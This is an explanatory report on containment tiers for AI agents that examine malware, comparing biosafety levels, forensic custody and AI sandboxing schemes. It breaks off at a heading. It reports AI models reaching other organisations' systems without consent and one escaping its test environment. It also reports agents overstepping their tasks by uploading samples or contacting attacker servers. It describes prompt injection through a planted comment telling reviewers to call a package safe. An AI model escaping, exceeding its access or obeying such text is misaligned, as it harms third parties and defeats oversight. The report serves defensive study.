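# Containment tiers for AI agents that examine malicious code and hazardous data

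## What the agent does and how the examination can go wrong

Malware analysis means examining suspicious software to find out what it does, whether it is harmful and how to stop it. Security companies, government response teams and software registry operators do this work daily. Since 2025, some have handed part of it to AI agents, which are language models that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as decompilers, web searches and test machines. The artifact, meaning the file, program, log or dataset under examination, may be harmful to run, read or release, so the work needs containment, which is the set of barriers and rules that keep the harm from spreading.

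Biology laboratories and forensic units already have such rules. Biology laboratories grade their containment in four levels, and forensic units record everyone who handles a piece of evidence. No agreed standard yet applies either practice to AI agents, so the four containment tiers in the following sections are an illustration based on published schemes.

### The analyst's work, and the agent's

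An analyst who receives a file must decide whether it is malicious, describe what it does, and list traces, such as network addresses, that others can use to recognise it. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) cites an estimate of about 732,000 new malicious samples a day, which is far too many for analysts to examine.

Static analysis means studying the artifact without running it. If the artifact is a script, the analyst can read it directly. But most serious malware arrives as a binary, a file of machine instructions with no source code, so the analyst has to work out the program's logic by reverse engineering. A decompiler helps by turning the instructions into something closer to readable code. Dynamic analysis means running the artifact and recording which files it writes and which addresses it contacts. Analysts do this in a sandbox, a computing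 environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. They need both methods. Toda and Mori (2026) point out in *CHASE* that static analysis cannot cope with code that a program assembles only while running, and that dynamic analysis can miss a payload that waits before it acts.

Project Ire, a prototype Microsoft announced in August 2025, is an agent that carries out the whole examination. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, automated tools first identify the file's type and structure. The system then rebuilds the program's control flow graph, a map of which instructions can lead to which others. The language model works through the program function by function, calling decompilers and other tools, and adds each finding to a log that Microsoft calls a chain of evidence. A validator checks the final report against that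 log. In one test, the model wrongly identified a function as anti-debugging code, and the validator flagged the claim as unsupported.

*AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, 2026) divides the work into agent-led and analyst-led styles. In the agent-led style, the agent plans, runs the tools and interprets the output. In both styles, the human analyst is supposed to verify the findings and take responsibility for the conclusions.

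Unlike a conventional sandbox, which writes a log and stops, an agent repeatedly reads the log, chooses a next step and takes it. In tests by Spence and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 196 calls per binary. Anything in the artifact can become input to a model that can also use tools.

### How well agents perform

Agents now do well on ordinary samples, and those using the newest models also do well on many hard ones. But their mistakes are difficult to spot, and their headline scores need careful interpretation. Recall is the share of malicious files that a system flags. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious. The false positive rate is the share of harmless files that the system flags.

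In an early test on a public collection of Windows drivers, Microsoft's Project Ire agent reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83. Microsoft then tried it on nearly 4,000 files that none of the company's other automated tools could classify. Precision was 0.89, the false positive rate was 4%, and recall fell to 0.26, so the agent missed about three in four malicious files. These figures imply that somewhat more than half of the files were malicious, and that high share raised the precision. If only one file in a hundred were malicious, an agent with the same recall and false positive rate would raise about fifteen false alarms for every true one.

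Later systems score much higher on easier material. Toda and Mori built CHASE, a team of agents that examines packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry where Python programmers share code. A supervising agent plans the investigation, one worker decodes hidden code, and another looks up web addresses and fetches remote files. CHASE caught 98.4% of 500 malicious packages and wrongly flagged two of 2,500 benign ones (0.08%). It took a median of 4.5 minutes per package, using small open models on a single graphics processor. But the malicious packages came from a public collection of known cases, and CHASE can consult a threat database. In Toda and Mori's worked example, the database showed that seven security vendors had already flagged the address in the code, a record that would not exist for a brand-new package.

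*Trident* (2026) tested a simpler arrangement in which Google's Gemini read sandbox reports on 500 malicious and 500 benign samples. Gemini caught 96.2% of the malware, close to CHASE's figure, but its false positive rate was 8.8%. If 100 of every 100,000 files were malicious, a system with CHASE's rates would raise about 98 correct alarms and 80 false ones, while one with Gemini's rates would raise about 96 correct alarms and nearly 8,800 false ones. *Trident* judges that rate too high for practical use, and has the model turn what it flags as suspicious into detection rules that researchers can test on software known to be harmless.

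An agent's accuracy depends a good deal on what surrounds the model. *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (2026) reports an agent that names the attack techniques in a binary with about 93% precision and 94% recall. When the researchers removed the written guideline that constrained the agent's reasoning, precision dropped to 78%.

An agent can reach a correct verdict without fully understanding the program, and full understanding has been harder to achieve. In February 2026, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues asked agents to find backdoors hidden in binaries, and the best model passed 49% of the tasks. Later that year, Spence and colleagues ran a harder test. Experts wrote 19 programs from scratch, so that no model could have seen them in training, and turned them into 262 binaries, about half of them heavily protected against analysis.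 GPT-6 Astra fully solved 82.3% of the binaries on which it produced a gradable result, compared with 31.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the malware tasks, where the agent had to undo an implant's effects without harming the user's data, the three models averaged 5.72, 2.06 and 0.19 points out of six, respectively.

GPT-6 Astra produced a gradable result on only 181 of the 262 binaries, largely because its safeguards led it to refuse the rest. It fully solved 57% of all 262. Without the safeguards and the spending cap, a single attempt succeeded 88.0% of the time. At least one of four attempts succeeded on 99.2% of the binaries, but an analyst with a real sample has no answer key to show which of the four is right.

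Long investigations also test whether an agent can notice that an earlier conclusion was wrong and correct everything that depended on it. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, tested this with fast16, a real sabotage toolkit from 2005. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, which republishes the SentinelLABS account, describes eight stages of new evidence. Earlier models working alone had at best taken fast16 for a rootkit, a tool for hiding in an operating system, and got no further. All three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol finished. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) reports that two of six model families finished and that both made real errors. SentinelLABS still considers supervision essential. People set the objective, exposed blind spots and kept the final say over publication.

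Human reviewers can miss an agent's mistakes because a wrong report can read as well as a right one. G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026) describes convincing AI-written reports that earned praise online despite being full of mistakes. Human experts can also be wrong when the agent is right. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, told Help Net Security about several cases in which Project Ire contradicted a human expert and was correct.

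These problems have not stopped organizations from using such agents. CrowdStrike, a security company, sells a malware analysis agent. The response team of Italy's digital agency used an OpenAI model to reconstruct a complete multi-stage infection (AgID, 2026). Hugging Face, an AI platform, had agents read more than 17,000 logged events after an intrusion (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

### An example package

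In a hypothetical case, a company's build system has pulled in a small Python library that nobody on the team remembers choosing. The library has been on PyPI for three days, and its name is one letter different from a popular library's. Its installation script contains a long encrypted block. No security vendor has any record of the library. The company gives it to an agent and asks whether the library is malicious and what it would have done to the machines that installed it.

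*eDySec* (2026) reports that two compromised versions of LiteLLM, an established PyPI package, appeared on the registry on 24 March 2026, and that PyPI now receives more than 500 malware reports a month. Toda and Mori mention a package that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, collecting 37,100 downloads. They also cite an earlier finding that 87.6% of malicious packages act as soon as someone installs or imports them. An examiner that installs a package to inspect it is therefore already running it. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), a study of the equivalent JavaScript registry, advises organisations to switch off installation scripts for packages they do not trust.

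The encrypted block is also typical. In one package that Toda and Mori dissect, such a block was a short instruction to fetch more code from a remote server. The harmful code was never in the package, and whoever controlled the server could change or remove it at any time.

### Four ways to fail

The artifact can escape. If the agent installs the example package on a machine still connected to the company network, the hidden code could collect the passwords on that machine and use them on other machines. *The Principle of Containment*, an editorial in the digital threats journal DTRAP, compares such careless testing to a virologist releasing a new virus to see what happens. It also acknowledges that containment is difficult because malware often detects a sandbox and behaves differently inside it. This tempts researchers to work without one, and their experiment then affects the internet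 they meant to protect.

The artifact's text can steer the agent even if no code runs, because language models do not reliably separate material to study from instructions to follow. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as instructions. For example, a comment in the example package might state that the security team has already cleared the package and that reviewers should report it as safe. A human analyst would find such a comment suspicious, but an agent might comply. Zeltser warns that samples may contain such text.

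Something much milder than a command, such as a function name, can also steer the agent. When Spence and colleagues removed the names of functions and variables from their binaries, the four weakest models lost between half and 71% of their scores, while GPT-6 Astra lost nothing. The weaker models evidently relied on the names, and in real malware the attacker chooses them. Project Ire had a minor case of this problem with a backdoor that contained a threat actor's name in plain text. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* reports that the agent declined to attribute the sample and described only the sample's behaviour. The operator's wording can also steer the agent, so Zeltser recommends describing a sample in neutral terms.

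An agent may also exceed its task without any hostile text prompting it. To identify the encrypted block, it might upload the example package to a public scanning service, where the attacker could notice it, or contact the attacker's server from the company's own address. Either act can be acceptable if someone has given permission. CHASE fetches remote files by design because the analysis often depends on them. Zeltser would have the agent ask before it uploads a file, installs a tool or runs the sample. The risk also exists outside malware work. Red Sky Alliance reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted in July and August 2026 that their models had reached other organisations' systems without consent, and Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) traces the Hugging Face intrusion to a model that had escaped its test environment.

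Finally, the agent can alter the evidence or lose the record of it. If it decrypts the block and saves the result over the original file, nobody can later show that the package it judged was the one the company downloaded. AgID observes that each stage of a multi-stage infection produces new files and data, which must all stay consistent within one investigation. During the fast16 tests, a run of GLM-5.2, an open model, lost 113 functions from its working database and had to restore them from a backup. Smaller errors are harder to catch. Zeltser tells analysts to check whether the agent reported a crashed tool as one that found nothing, or mistook a tool's own help text for a trace of the malware.

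### What biosafety and forensics were built for

Biosafety levels are meant to protect laboratory workers and people outside the laboratory from pathogens. Each level, from BSL-1 to BSL-4, is a set of laboratory practices, equipment and building features, and the precautions become stricter as the danger grows. Primary containment, such as a ventilated cabinet, immediately surrounds the hazard, and secondary containment is the room around the cabinet. In malware analysis, the sandbox corresponds roughly to the cabinet and the isolated network to the room.

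Chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. It lets a court or a second examiner check that the exhibit in front of them is the one from the scene. For digital evidence, investigators also compute a hash, a short value calculated from a file, when the file arrives and again later. If the two values differ, the file has changed.

Biosafety practice therefore mainly addresses the escape of the artifact, and forensic practice altered or missing evidence. Steering and overreach have no close counterpart in either field, because physical samples don't contain written instructions for the examiner and laboratory tools don't send samples elsewhere on their own. The nearest parallels are a technician who ignores protocol and an examiner who has heard too much of the detective's theory. Some remedies for these human problems also apply to agents.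 For example, Zeltser's advice to hide earlier reports from the agent is much like keeping a detective's theory from a fingerprint examiner. But these remedies assume that the examiner will not follow instructions in the exhibit, which is uncertain when the examiner is an agent.

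## How biosafety laboratories set a containment level

Two manuals shape how laboratories around the world contain pathogens. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which dates from 2020 and is still current. The World Health Organization (WHO) published its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* the same year. Under both, a laboratory starts with a risk assessment, which is a judgement of how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. American laboratories then use the assessment to choose one of four biosafety levels. WHO recommended the same until 2020. Its reasons for stopping matter for AI agents that examine malware, because a four-tier scheme for them copies the format that WHO gave up.

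### The four levels

Each level keeps the requirements of the one below and adds its own, as the trade magazine Lab Manager explains.

BSL-1 is for well-understood microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Staff work at an open bench and follow ordinary good practice, such as washing their hands, keeping food out of the room and never pipetting by mouth. The room needs a sink and surfaces that are easy to clean.

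BSL-2 is for pathogens that cause moderately severe human disease, such as salmonella. Staff are trained in the pathogens they handle, and outsiders may not enter during work. The main new equipment is the biological safety cabinet, which draws air away from the worker and filters it. Staff use it for steps that produce aerosols, which are particles fine enough to inhale. The laboratory also needs an eyewash and a way to decontaminate waste, usually an autoclave, which kills microbes with pressurised steam.

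BSL-3 is for pathogens, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled. All open work with the pathogen takes place in a cabinet or similar enclosure, even steps that seem unlikely to produce aerosols. Most of the changes from BSL-2 are in the building. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a review of certification systems, describes laboratories separated from other work areas by double doors and airlocks. Fans keep the air pressure inside lower than outside, so that air leaks inward, and high-efficiency (HEPA) filters clean the exhaust.

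BSL-4 is for pathogens such as Marburg virus, which are often fatal and have little or no treatment. WHO describes two designs. In one, all work happens inside sealed cabinets that staff reach into through built-in gloves. In the other, staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply. In both, staff change all their clothing on entering and leaving, nobody works alone, and colleagues outside can watch and record what happens inside. Exhaust air passes through two HEPA filters in a row in case the first fails. All waste must be free of live pathogens before it leaves.

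The lower containment levels mostly govern what people do, and the higher ones add more and more equipment. This shift was later one of WHO's complaints.

### Risk group and biosafety level

A pathogen also belongs to a risk group, numbered 1 to 4, which people often confuse with the biosafety level. The risk group describes the danger the organism itself poses to a healthy adult, according to Virginia Tech's *Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels*. Group 1 organisms do not normally cause disease. Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Group 3 organisms cause serious or fatal disease that doctors may be able to prevent or treat, and for group 4 they usually can't. The biosafety level describes the conditions for a particular piece of work. The two correlate but are not equivalent, according to St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*, written for the college's own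 researchers, and a risk assessment determines how closely they match.

A pathogen's risk group also depends on where the laboratory is. A disease already common in a region poses less of a threat there than one the local population has never encountered, so WHO intended each country to draw up its own list. In *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards*, Kojima, Booth and colleagues report that many users overlooked this and applied the groups internationally, even though countries describe groups and levels inconsistently.

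The shared numbering encouraged laboratories to assume that group 3 meant BSL-3 and group 4 meant BSL-4, whatever the procedure, and many then skipped the risk assessment. Kojima and colleagues give the example of Ebola virus, which laboratories typically handled only in high containment, whatever they were doing with it. They suspect that this habit led to expensive laboratories being built that nobody needed. To show why the procedure matters, WHO notes that Ebola virus in a closed vial of blood poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood.

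People can make the same mistake with malware. The label "ransomware" describes what a file can do, but an analyst who only reads the file faces much less danger than one who runs it.

### One pathogen, five procedures

WHO describes risk assessment as a cycle. Staff gather information about the pathogen, the procedure, the equipment, the building and the people. They then estimate the risk, decide how to reduce it, choose and install specific measures, and review the result, usually once a year, and whenever something important changes.

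Laboratories estimate risk by grading likelihood and consequence separately. Likelihood is the chance that someone comes into contact with the pathogen or that it gets out, and consequence is the harm that would follow. A centrifuge makes exposure more likely because it can throw droplets into the air, while a pathogen that can infect with only a few organisms makes exposure worse but no more likely. WHO grades likelihood as unlikely, possible or likely, and consequence as negligible, moderate or severe. A grid combines the two grades into an initial risk, from very low to very high. The laboratory then compares this with the risk it is prepared to accept and adds measures until the remaining risk is below that level. If it can't reduce the risk enough, the work should not go ahead.

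WHO's worked example uses one unnamed pathogen that spreads through the air, infects at a low dose and responds to treatment. The example's sputum samples and antibiotic tests suggest something like tuberculosis.

| Procedure | Likelihood / consequence | Initial risk | Measures | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on an inactivated sputum sample | Unlikely / negligible | Very low | Basic precautions | Very low |
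| Smear of a sputum sample, viewed under a microscope | Unlikely / moderate | Low | Basic precautions | Low |
| Growth on solid medium to test antibiotics | Possible / moderate | Medium | Basic precautions plus, for example, respirators | Low |
| Growth in under 50 ml of liquid to characterise strains, some drug-resistant | Likely / moderate | High | Basic precautions plus, for example, a safety cabinet | Low to medium |
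| Growth in more than 10 litres to infect animals by aerosol | Possible / severe | High | Basic precautions plus, for example, a safety cabinet and respirators | Medium |

In the first row, treatment has already made the sample harmless, so the test needs no special precautions even though the organism is dangerous. Growing the pathogen raises the risk because far more of it could escape. In the last row, the experimenters also put it into the air on purpose. WHO adds that if the pathogen has been eradicated worldwide, the same procedures carry a very high initial risk and call for maximum containment.

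American laboratories make a similar distinction using biosafety levels. They commonly handle patient samples that may contain the tuberculosis bacterium, a group 3 organism, at BSL-2 if the work produces no aerosols, and move to BSL-3 to grow it. People ran rapid COVID-19 tests at home, while laboratories that isolated the live virus used heightened precautions. WHO cites that range, with genetic testing in between, as a model of the approach.

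The last two rows of the table are both graded "high", one because an accident is likely and the other because an accident would be severe, and WHO suggests different measures for them. A laboratory therefore needs to know the reason for a grade before it can decide what to install. WHO calls the grid a simplified example and wants professional judgement to remain part of the process. It also expects staff competence to affect the likelihood of an accident more than any other factor. In a malware assessment, the reliability of the AI agent would also affect that likelihood.

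### Samples of unknown content

A diagnostic laboratory seldom knows what a sample contains until it has tested it, but an unknown sample doesn't automatically go to the highest containment level. WHO expects basic precautions to be enough for most clinical and diagnostic work. Staff wear gloves when handling anything that might reasonably contain a pathogen, avoid splashing and clean up with an effective disinfectant.

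A sample's context can raise the level of caution. Samples from an unexplained outbreak may arrive with too little information for a full assessment, so WHO advises staff to treat them all as potentially infectious and to ask for the patient's medical details, where the sample came from, the number and severity of other cases, and the suspected route of infection. National authorities or WHO can issue temporary handling rules until the cause is known. Staff treat unlabelled material found in a freezer more strictly. They assume it is infectious, decontaminate it, throw it away and report a near miss, because a missing label means that a procedure has failed.

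For the example package, the equivalent questions would be who published it, what the build system did after installing it, and whether other companies have run into the same name. But an attacker can design a malicious package to look safe. Nobody does this with dangerous blood samples, and most samples that reach a hospital laboratory are harmless. Unknown software therefore deserves more initial caution than an unknown blood sample, and reassuring details inside it deserve less weight than a patient's records.

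### Why WHO gave up fixed levels

Kojima and six colleagues, who all later worked on WHO's fourth edition, argued for the change in 2018, partly because people confused risk groups with levels and partly because the higher levels drew attention and money to ventilation and building systems and away from training. They cited a review that traced most of the recent laboratory infections it examined to people rather than failed engineering. Staff had misused protective equipment, worked without written procedures or proper training, relied on an inadequate risk assessment, or ignored the assessment they had.

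Diagnostic methods had also changed. The first WHO manual appeared in 1983, and Kojima and colleagues date the invention of the polymerase chain reaction to the same year. This method detects a pathogen's genetic material without growing the pathogen. Many diagnoses that once required a live culture no longer do, but rules tied to the organism's name did not reflect this. Poorer countries suffered most because they tried to build high-containment laboratories that they could not afford to run.

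The fourth edition replaces the levels with three sets of measures. Core requirements apply to every laboratory and cover good technique, training, basic room design, and plans for waste and emergencies. A laboratory chooses heightened control measures to address the specific risks of its work, such as equipment that captures aerosols for a procedure that creates them. Maximum containment measures are for the rare work in which a failure could be catastrophic.

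Parts of the old system survive. WHO acknowledges that a maximum-containment laboratory is what it used to call BSL-4, and most of the requirements for one are still compulsory. The core requirements are a fixed minimum, much as BSL-1 was, but they are more demanding. The main change is in the middle of the range, where a laboratory no longer has to adopt all of BSL-2 or BSL-3 as a package. Kojima and colleagues describe the result as more continuous than the old classification.

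One argument for choosing safeguards individually is that they can create risks of their own. WHO gives the example of wearing several layers of gloves, which makes hands clumsier and accidents more likely. A laboratory that adopts a whole package of safeguards because of its containment level may take on such measures for no benefit.

WHO therefore objects more to assigning a grade by the hazard's name and applying every measure attached to it than to grades themselves. Tiers for AI malware analysis can meet that objection, provided that someone sets the tier after looking at the artifact, the task and the agent, and that the operator can add or drop a particular measure for a stated reason.

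The new approach has its own weakness because it relies more on the local risk assessment, and Kojima and colleagues listed bad or ignored risk assessments among the causes of infection. A badly run laboratory will probably write a bad assessment, whereas the old rules would at least have required it to buy the cabinet. The core requirements limit the harm a bad assessment can do, and WHO tells laboratories to follow national regulations first. But Kojima and colleagues do not compare accident rates under the two approaches, so the case for the change rests on reasoning about causes and costs.

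### The evidence for individual measures

Laboratories test many of their safeguards individually. WHO wants staff to test every HEPA filter in a maximum-containment laboratory at least once a year. A respirator with a protection factor of 10 cuts the wearer's exposure at least tenfold, but only if it fits and is used properly, so laboratories test the fit on each wearer. Such testing is sometimes a reason to choose a simpler device. The common Class II cabinet protects both the worker and the sample, but a poor position in the room or a change in ventilation can easily disturb its complex airflow. WHO suggests that the simpler Class I cabinet may be the more sustainable choice where the sample needs no protection.

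Much less is known about whether the measures, taken together, prevent infections. The International Society for Infectious Diseases' *Guide to Infection Control* (2019) reports a lack of research on safe practice in the daily work of diagnostic laboratories. It also reports that in about half of laboratory infections, investigators can't identify the source, the procedure or the mistake. That figure weakens the argument that people cause most infections, because unnoticed equipment failures may have caused some of the unexplained cases.

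Kojima and colleagues find no evidence that complex containment facilities improve safety in routine diagnostic work or in research that avoids high concentrations and large volumes. This lack of evidence does not show that the facilities have no benefit, and the finding does not cover the work they were built for. Good evidence would also be hard to collect. High-containment laboratories handle more dangerous pathogens and employ more specialised staff, so a simple comparison of infection rates would reveal little about the building's effect.

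Even routine maintenance rests partly on custom. *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a project to find the evidence behind laboratory practice, lists basic questions that still need research, including how often a laboratory should recertify its cabinets and filters, whether it must fumigate a cabinet before recertifying it, and how to test whether a room is airtight. The project describes some current practice as "folklore" that continues because "it's always been done this way".

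WHO recommends that laboratories choose heightened measures based on published evidence where it exists, and otherwise test the measures themselves and publish the results. Operators of malware sandboxes can do this testing more easily because they can run a harmless test program inside a sandbox thousands of times and count how often anything gets out, which no one could do with a live pathogen and human staff.

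### What the levels are still good for

The United States kept its levels, and there are good reasons to. A scientist who hears that a laboratory is BSL-3 immediately knows roughly what kind of doors, air handling and working habits to expect. Levels also give inspectors something to check. *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories* scored 32 European laboratories, 25 BSL-3 and seven BSL-4, against a single checklist in 2016 and 2017. On the ventilation barrier, nine of the BSL-3 laboratories got full marks, while two scored only 0.58 out of 1.

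Critics of levels can use the same result. All 25 laboratories called themselves BSL-3, though some had much weaker ventilation than others. A level is falsely precise because people can read the number as a fixed amount of safety, when it names a list of requirements that a laboratory may not meet. But the gap was found with a checklist, which depends on agreed requirements. A laboratory that had chosen its own measures from a menu would be harder to inspect, because the inspector would first have to judge whether it had chosen well.

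Levels also give rule-makers a threshold for setting duties, which would be hard to write if every laboratory had its own combination of measures. In August 2026, NIH proposed a new biosafety policy for the institutions it funds, and public comments closed on 19 October. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend rules written for genetic engineering to all biohazards and move the risk-group lists into supporting material. Yet the draft still relies on levels for reporting accidents. Institutions would have to report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including potential exposures, but only certain kinds at BSL-2, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026).

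The danger is that people may treat a convenient number as a rule. The American manual is only advisory, and its editors stress that no single document can cover every combination of risks and precautions. They also concede, in CDC's foreword, that some people use it as a regulation.

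## Assigning a tier to an artifact, a task and an agent

Computer scientists borrowed from biosafety long before AI agents could examine malware. In 2003 a Canadian university based its computer virus laboratory's rules on a biohazard manual, and in 2007 the planners of an American test network sorted malware into classes numbered like biosafety levels. Newer schemes grade an agent's surroundings, hazardous data or the safeguards around a model. None of these schemes grades the artifact, the task and the agent together, so the four-tier table below combines parts of all of them as an illustration.

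### A virus laboratory in Calgary

The University of Calgary ran a course in which students learned about computer viruses partly by writing one. Aycock and Barker (2004), in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory*, describe the room where they did it. The rules of conduct started from Health Canada's biohazard protocols, because biologists had decades of experience with dangerous material. Aycock and Barker divide their safeguards into five kinds:

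- Legal: about a tenth of the course covered the law on malware, and students signed an agreement that the university's lawyers had written.
- Ethical: another tenth covered ethics, with a written assignment.
- Social: students worked in pairs, and a machine would not start a session until both partners had logged in. Both answered for whatever happened in it.
- Behavioural: a written protocol applied to everyone, including the instructor. People entered one at a time with their own key cards, and nobody carried a phone or a disk past a line of bright tape on the floor.
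- Technical: the room had no outside network connection, students could work only inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs as a program), and the equipment mixed several operating systems so that escaped code would have trouble spreading.

The biohazard protocols helped Aycock and Barker with access, daily operation and training, but they write that the analogy "breaks down after a certain point". It broke down for them on transmission, because a computer virus can leave on a disk or over a wireless link, so they had to write their own rules for storage media and electronic devices. They had planned to let students bring disks in but not take any out, and dropped the plan when reviewers objected.

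Four of the five kinds of safeguard work on people and lose most of their effect when the examiner is an agent, which cannot sign a contract or fear prosecution. A second copy of the same model makes a poor partner because it will probably make the same mistakes. The paired login is still useful if the partner is a human who must approve certain steps. Nobody knows how much each safeguard contributed in Calgary, since Aycock and Barker left measuring the nontechnical ones for later. Students there also had to build a mechanism into any virus they wrote to stop it from working outside the laboratory machines or after December 2003, a precaution that analysts of captured malware lack.

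Calgary applied the same rules to everything in the room, but an organisation that examines many kinds of malware needs a way to tell them apart.

### Ranking malware by whether a scanner knows it

The DETER testbed was a shared set of machines that security researchers used over the internet. Running real malware there required disconnecting the whole testbed, so most researchers used simulated worms instead. In 2007, *A Plan for Malware Containment in the DETER Testbed*, by Ostrenga, Schwab and Braden, proposed letting remote users run some real samples. It sorted malware into classes that loosely follow the biosafety levels, using signatures, which are patterns that antivirus scanners and intrusion detectors look for.

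| Class | Malware |
|---|---|
| 1 | Does not change from one generation to the next, and current signatures match it |
| 2 | Changes form, but every form decrypts to a body with a known signature |
| 3A | Rewrites itself so that some forms match no known signature |
| 3B | Infects firmware or other permanent storage apart from the hard drive |
| 4 | Unknown, including anything newly found in the wild |

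The plan fully supported only classes 1 and 2. Staff might admit some class 3 samples case by case, and class 4 would still need a completely isolated "clean room". Ostrenga and colleagues call the classes tentative and expect experts to disagree about particular samples.

According to *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI* (stepanlos, 2023), the American biosafety manual ranks hazards by how easily a pathogen infects, how severe the disease is, how it spreads, what the work involves and where the pathogen came from. Most of DETER's classes depend instead on whether a scanner recognises the sample. A worm that has wrecked thousands of computers is therefore class 1 once scanners recognise it, while a new program that only shows unwanted advertisements is class 4. Ebola virus would be class 1 under the same rule, because laboratories have reliable tests for it.

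The classes rank samples by how well DETER's clean-up after an experiment would work on them. Staff scanned the logs and other results for leftover malware before releasing them, and a scanner can remove only malware it recognises. Class 3B is defined by what the malware does, but it fits the same ranking because DETER cleaned its machines by wiping their disks, which does not remove malware in the firmware.

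Recognition also limits the damage from an escape, because scanners elsewhere can stop a known sample, though only on machines that run them. Known malware can still do harm. For example, Ostrenga and colleagues wanted to study worms and botnets that "chronically infect" computers on the internet.

Applying DETER's ranking to agents would take a lot of resources, because malware analysts routinely handle unknown files, which were an exception on a research testbed. Under DETER's rule, the example package would go to the clean room, and so would nearly every other new upload to a software registry. As stepanlos notes, the American manual calls for stricter safeguards than may be necessary when data are lacking. That supports extra caution with unknown software, but not maximum containment for every unknown file. Whether an artifact is recognized is better treated as evidence about whether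 a particular control will work. The harm the artifact could do then determines how much a failure would matter. These two judgements correspond to the likelihood and consequence that WHO asks laboratories to grade separately.

Ostrenga and colleagues also assumed "evil intent in the malware but not in the experimenters". They allowed for human error, but not for an experimenter who follows instructions contained in the sample. An agent might do that, so the tier must also depend on the agent's abilities and access.

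### Grading the agent's surroundings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades the conditions in which an agent works. The hazard it considers is the agent itself, which may damage systems by accident during a test or try to break out because the test requires it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, describes a protocol with three axes. The tooling axis covers limits on which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. The host axis covers the barriers that keep the model from taking over the machine that hosts the sandbox, and the network axis covers the model's contact with other systems, including the internet.

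Each axis has its own numbered level. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of sandbox software, cites the combination T0.H2.N2. It interprets H2 as a setting for an actively hostile program and N2 as no outgoing network traffic. But it interprets T0 as a machine with a single operator, which doesn't fit an axis about tools. Codes this short are easy to misread, so an operator who records one should also write out its meaning.

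At AISI, a senior owner and a technical lead choose the settings for each evaluation. Its engineering playbook, released in June 2026, also matches containment to the risk of the work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses only two levels. Its *hardening high risk evals* describes an evaluation platform where operators mark each task "standard" or "strict" and can add exceptions to "strict" for internet access, a graphics processor or tools that run on the model provider's side. The internet exception can cover every website, so two "strict" tasks may differ completely in what they can reach, although the settings record the difference.

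*Securing autonomous agents* (2026), from the security vendor Delinea, applies biosafety levels to AI agents, with the agent in place of the pathogen. A sandbox on the agent's machine is primary containment, and a proxy that checks its traffic to company systems is secondary containment. Four of the five rows in the comparison table name a product Delinea promotes, which is a reason to be wary of how neatly the mapping fits. Still, the mapping sensibly takes account of what an agent can access. An agent that can open files on a laptop but has no path to production credentials counts as BSL-2, while one with supervised access to production databases counts as BSL-3 or BSL-4.

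Delinea also acknowledges limits to the comparison. Harm can flow inward to an agent, whereas no laboratory has to plan for a case in which "the pathogen convinced the researcher to remove" a protective suit. Attackers can adapt to a control once they know about it, so annual inspections are too infrequent. Since no standard risk assessment links an agent and task to a particular level, Delinea calls its mapping a heuristic and warns other vendors against implying that it has regulatory standing.

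### Data that is dangerous to read

Some datasets can do harm without containing executable code, because a person or a model can learn something dangerous from them. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for newly created data about pathogens in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. The name refers to biosafety levels (BSLs), but they stress that the two systems are otherwise unconnected, so data at BDL-3 need not come from a BSL-3 laboratory.

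| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing on the list below; most biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Managed access, with logs and limits on downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals move between hosts, persist or evade detection | Verified identity and hardware keys |
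| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans transmissible, severe or resistant to treatment | Approval of each use, in a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Advance screening of users, in a trusted research environment |

In a trusted research environment, researchers bring their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England already work this way with patient records.

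The evidence is strongest for the lower part of the scale. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When some of the researchers behind the BDLs later trained it on sequences from such viruses, its predictions improved. Those tests used sequences, but the higher levels are based on the assumption that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that holds widely, the levels will need revision.

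WHO relies on local assessment, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues want clear rules that leave little to local opinion. They criticise existing policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment. Their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase, but they would have a new Pathogen Data Board turn it into objective rules. A malware operator can use some of each approach. Fixed rules can cover whether a scanner recognises a file and whether the task involves running it, because anyone can check those facts, but it takes expert judgement to decide whether a particular agent could break out of a particular sandbox.

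### What became of AI Safety Levels

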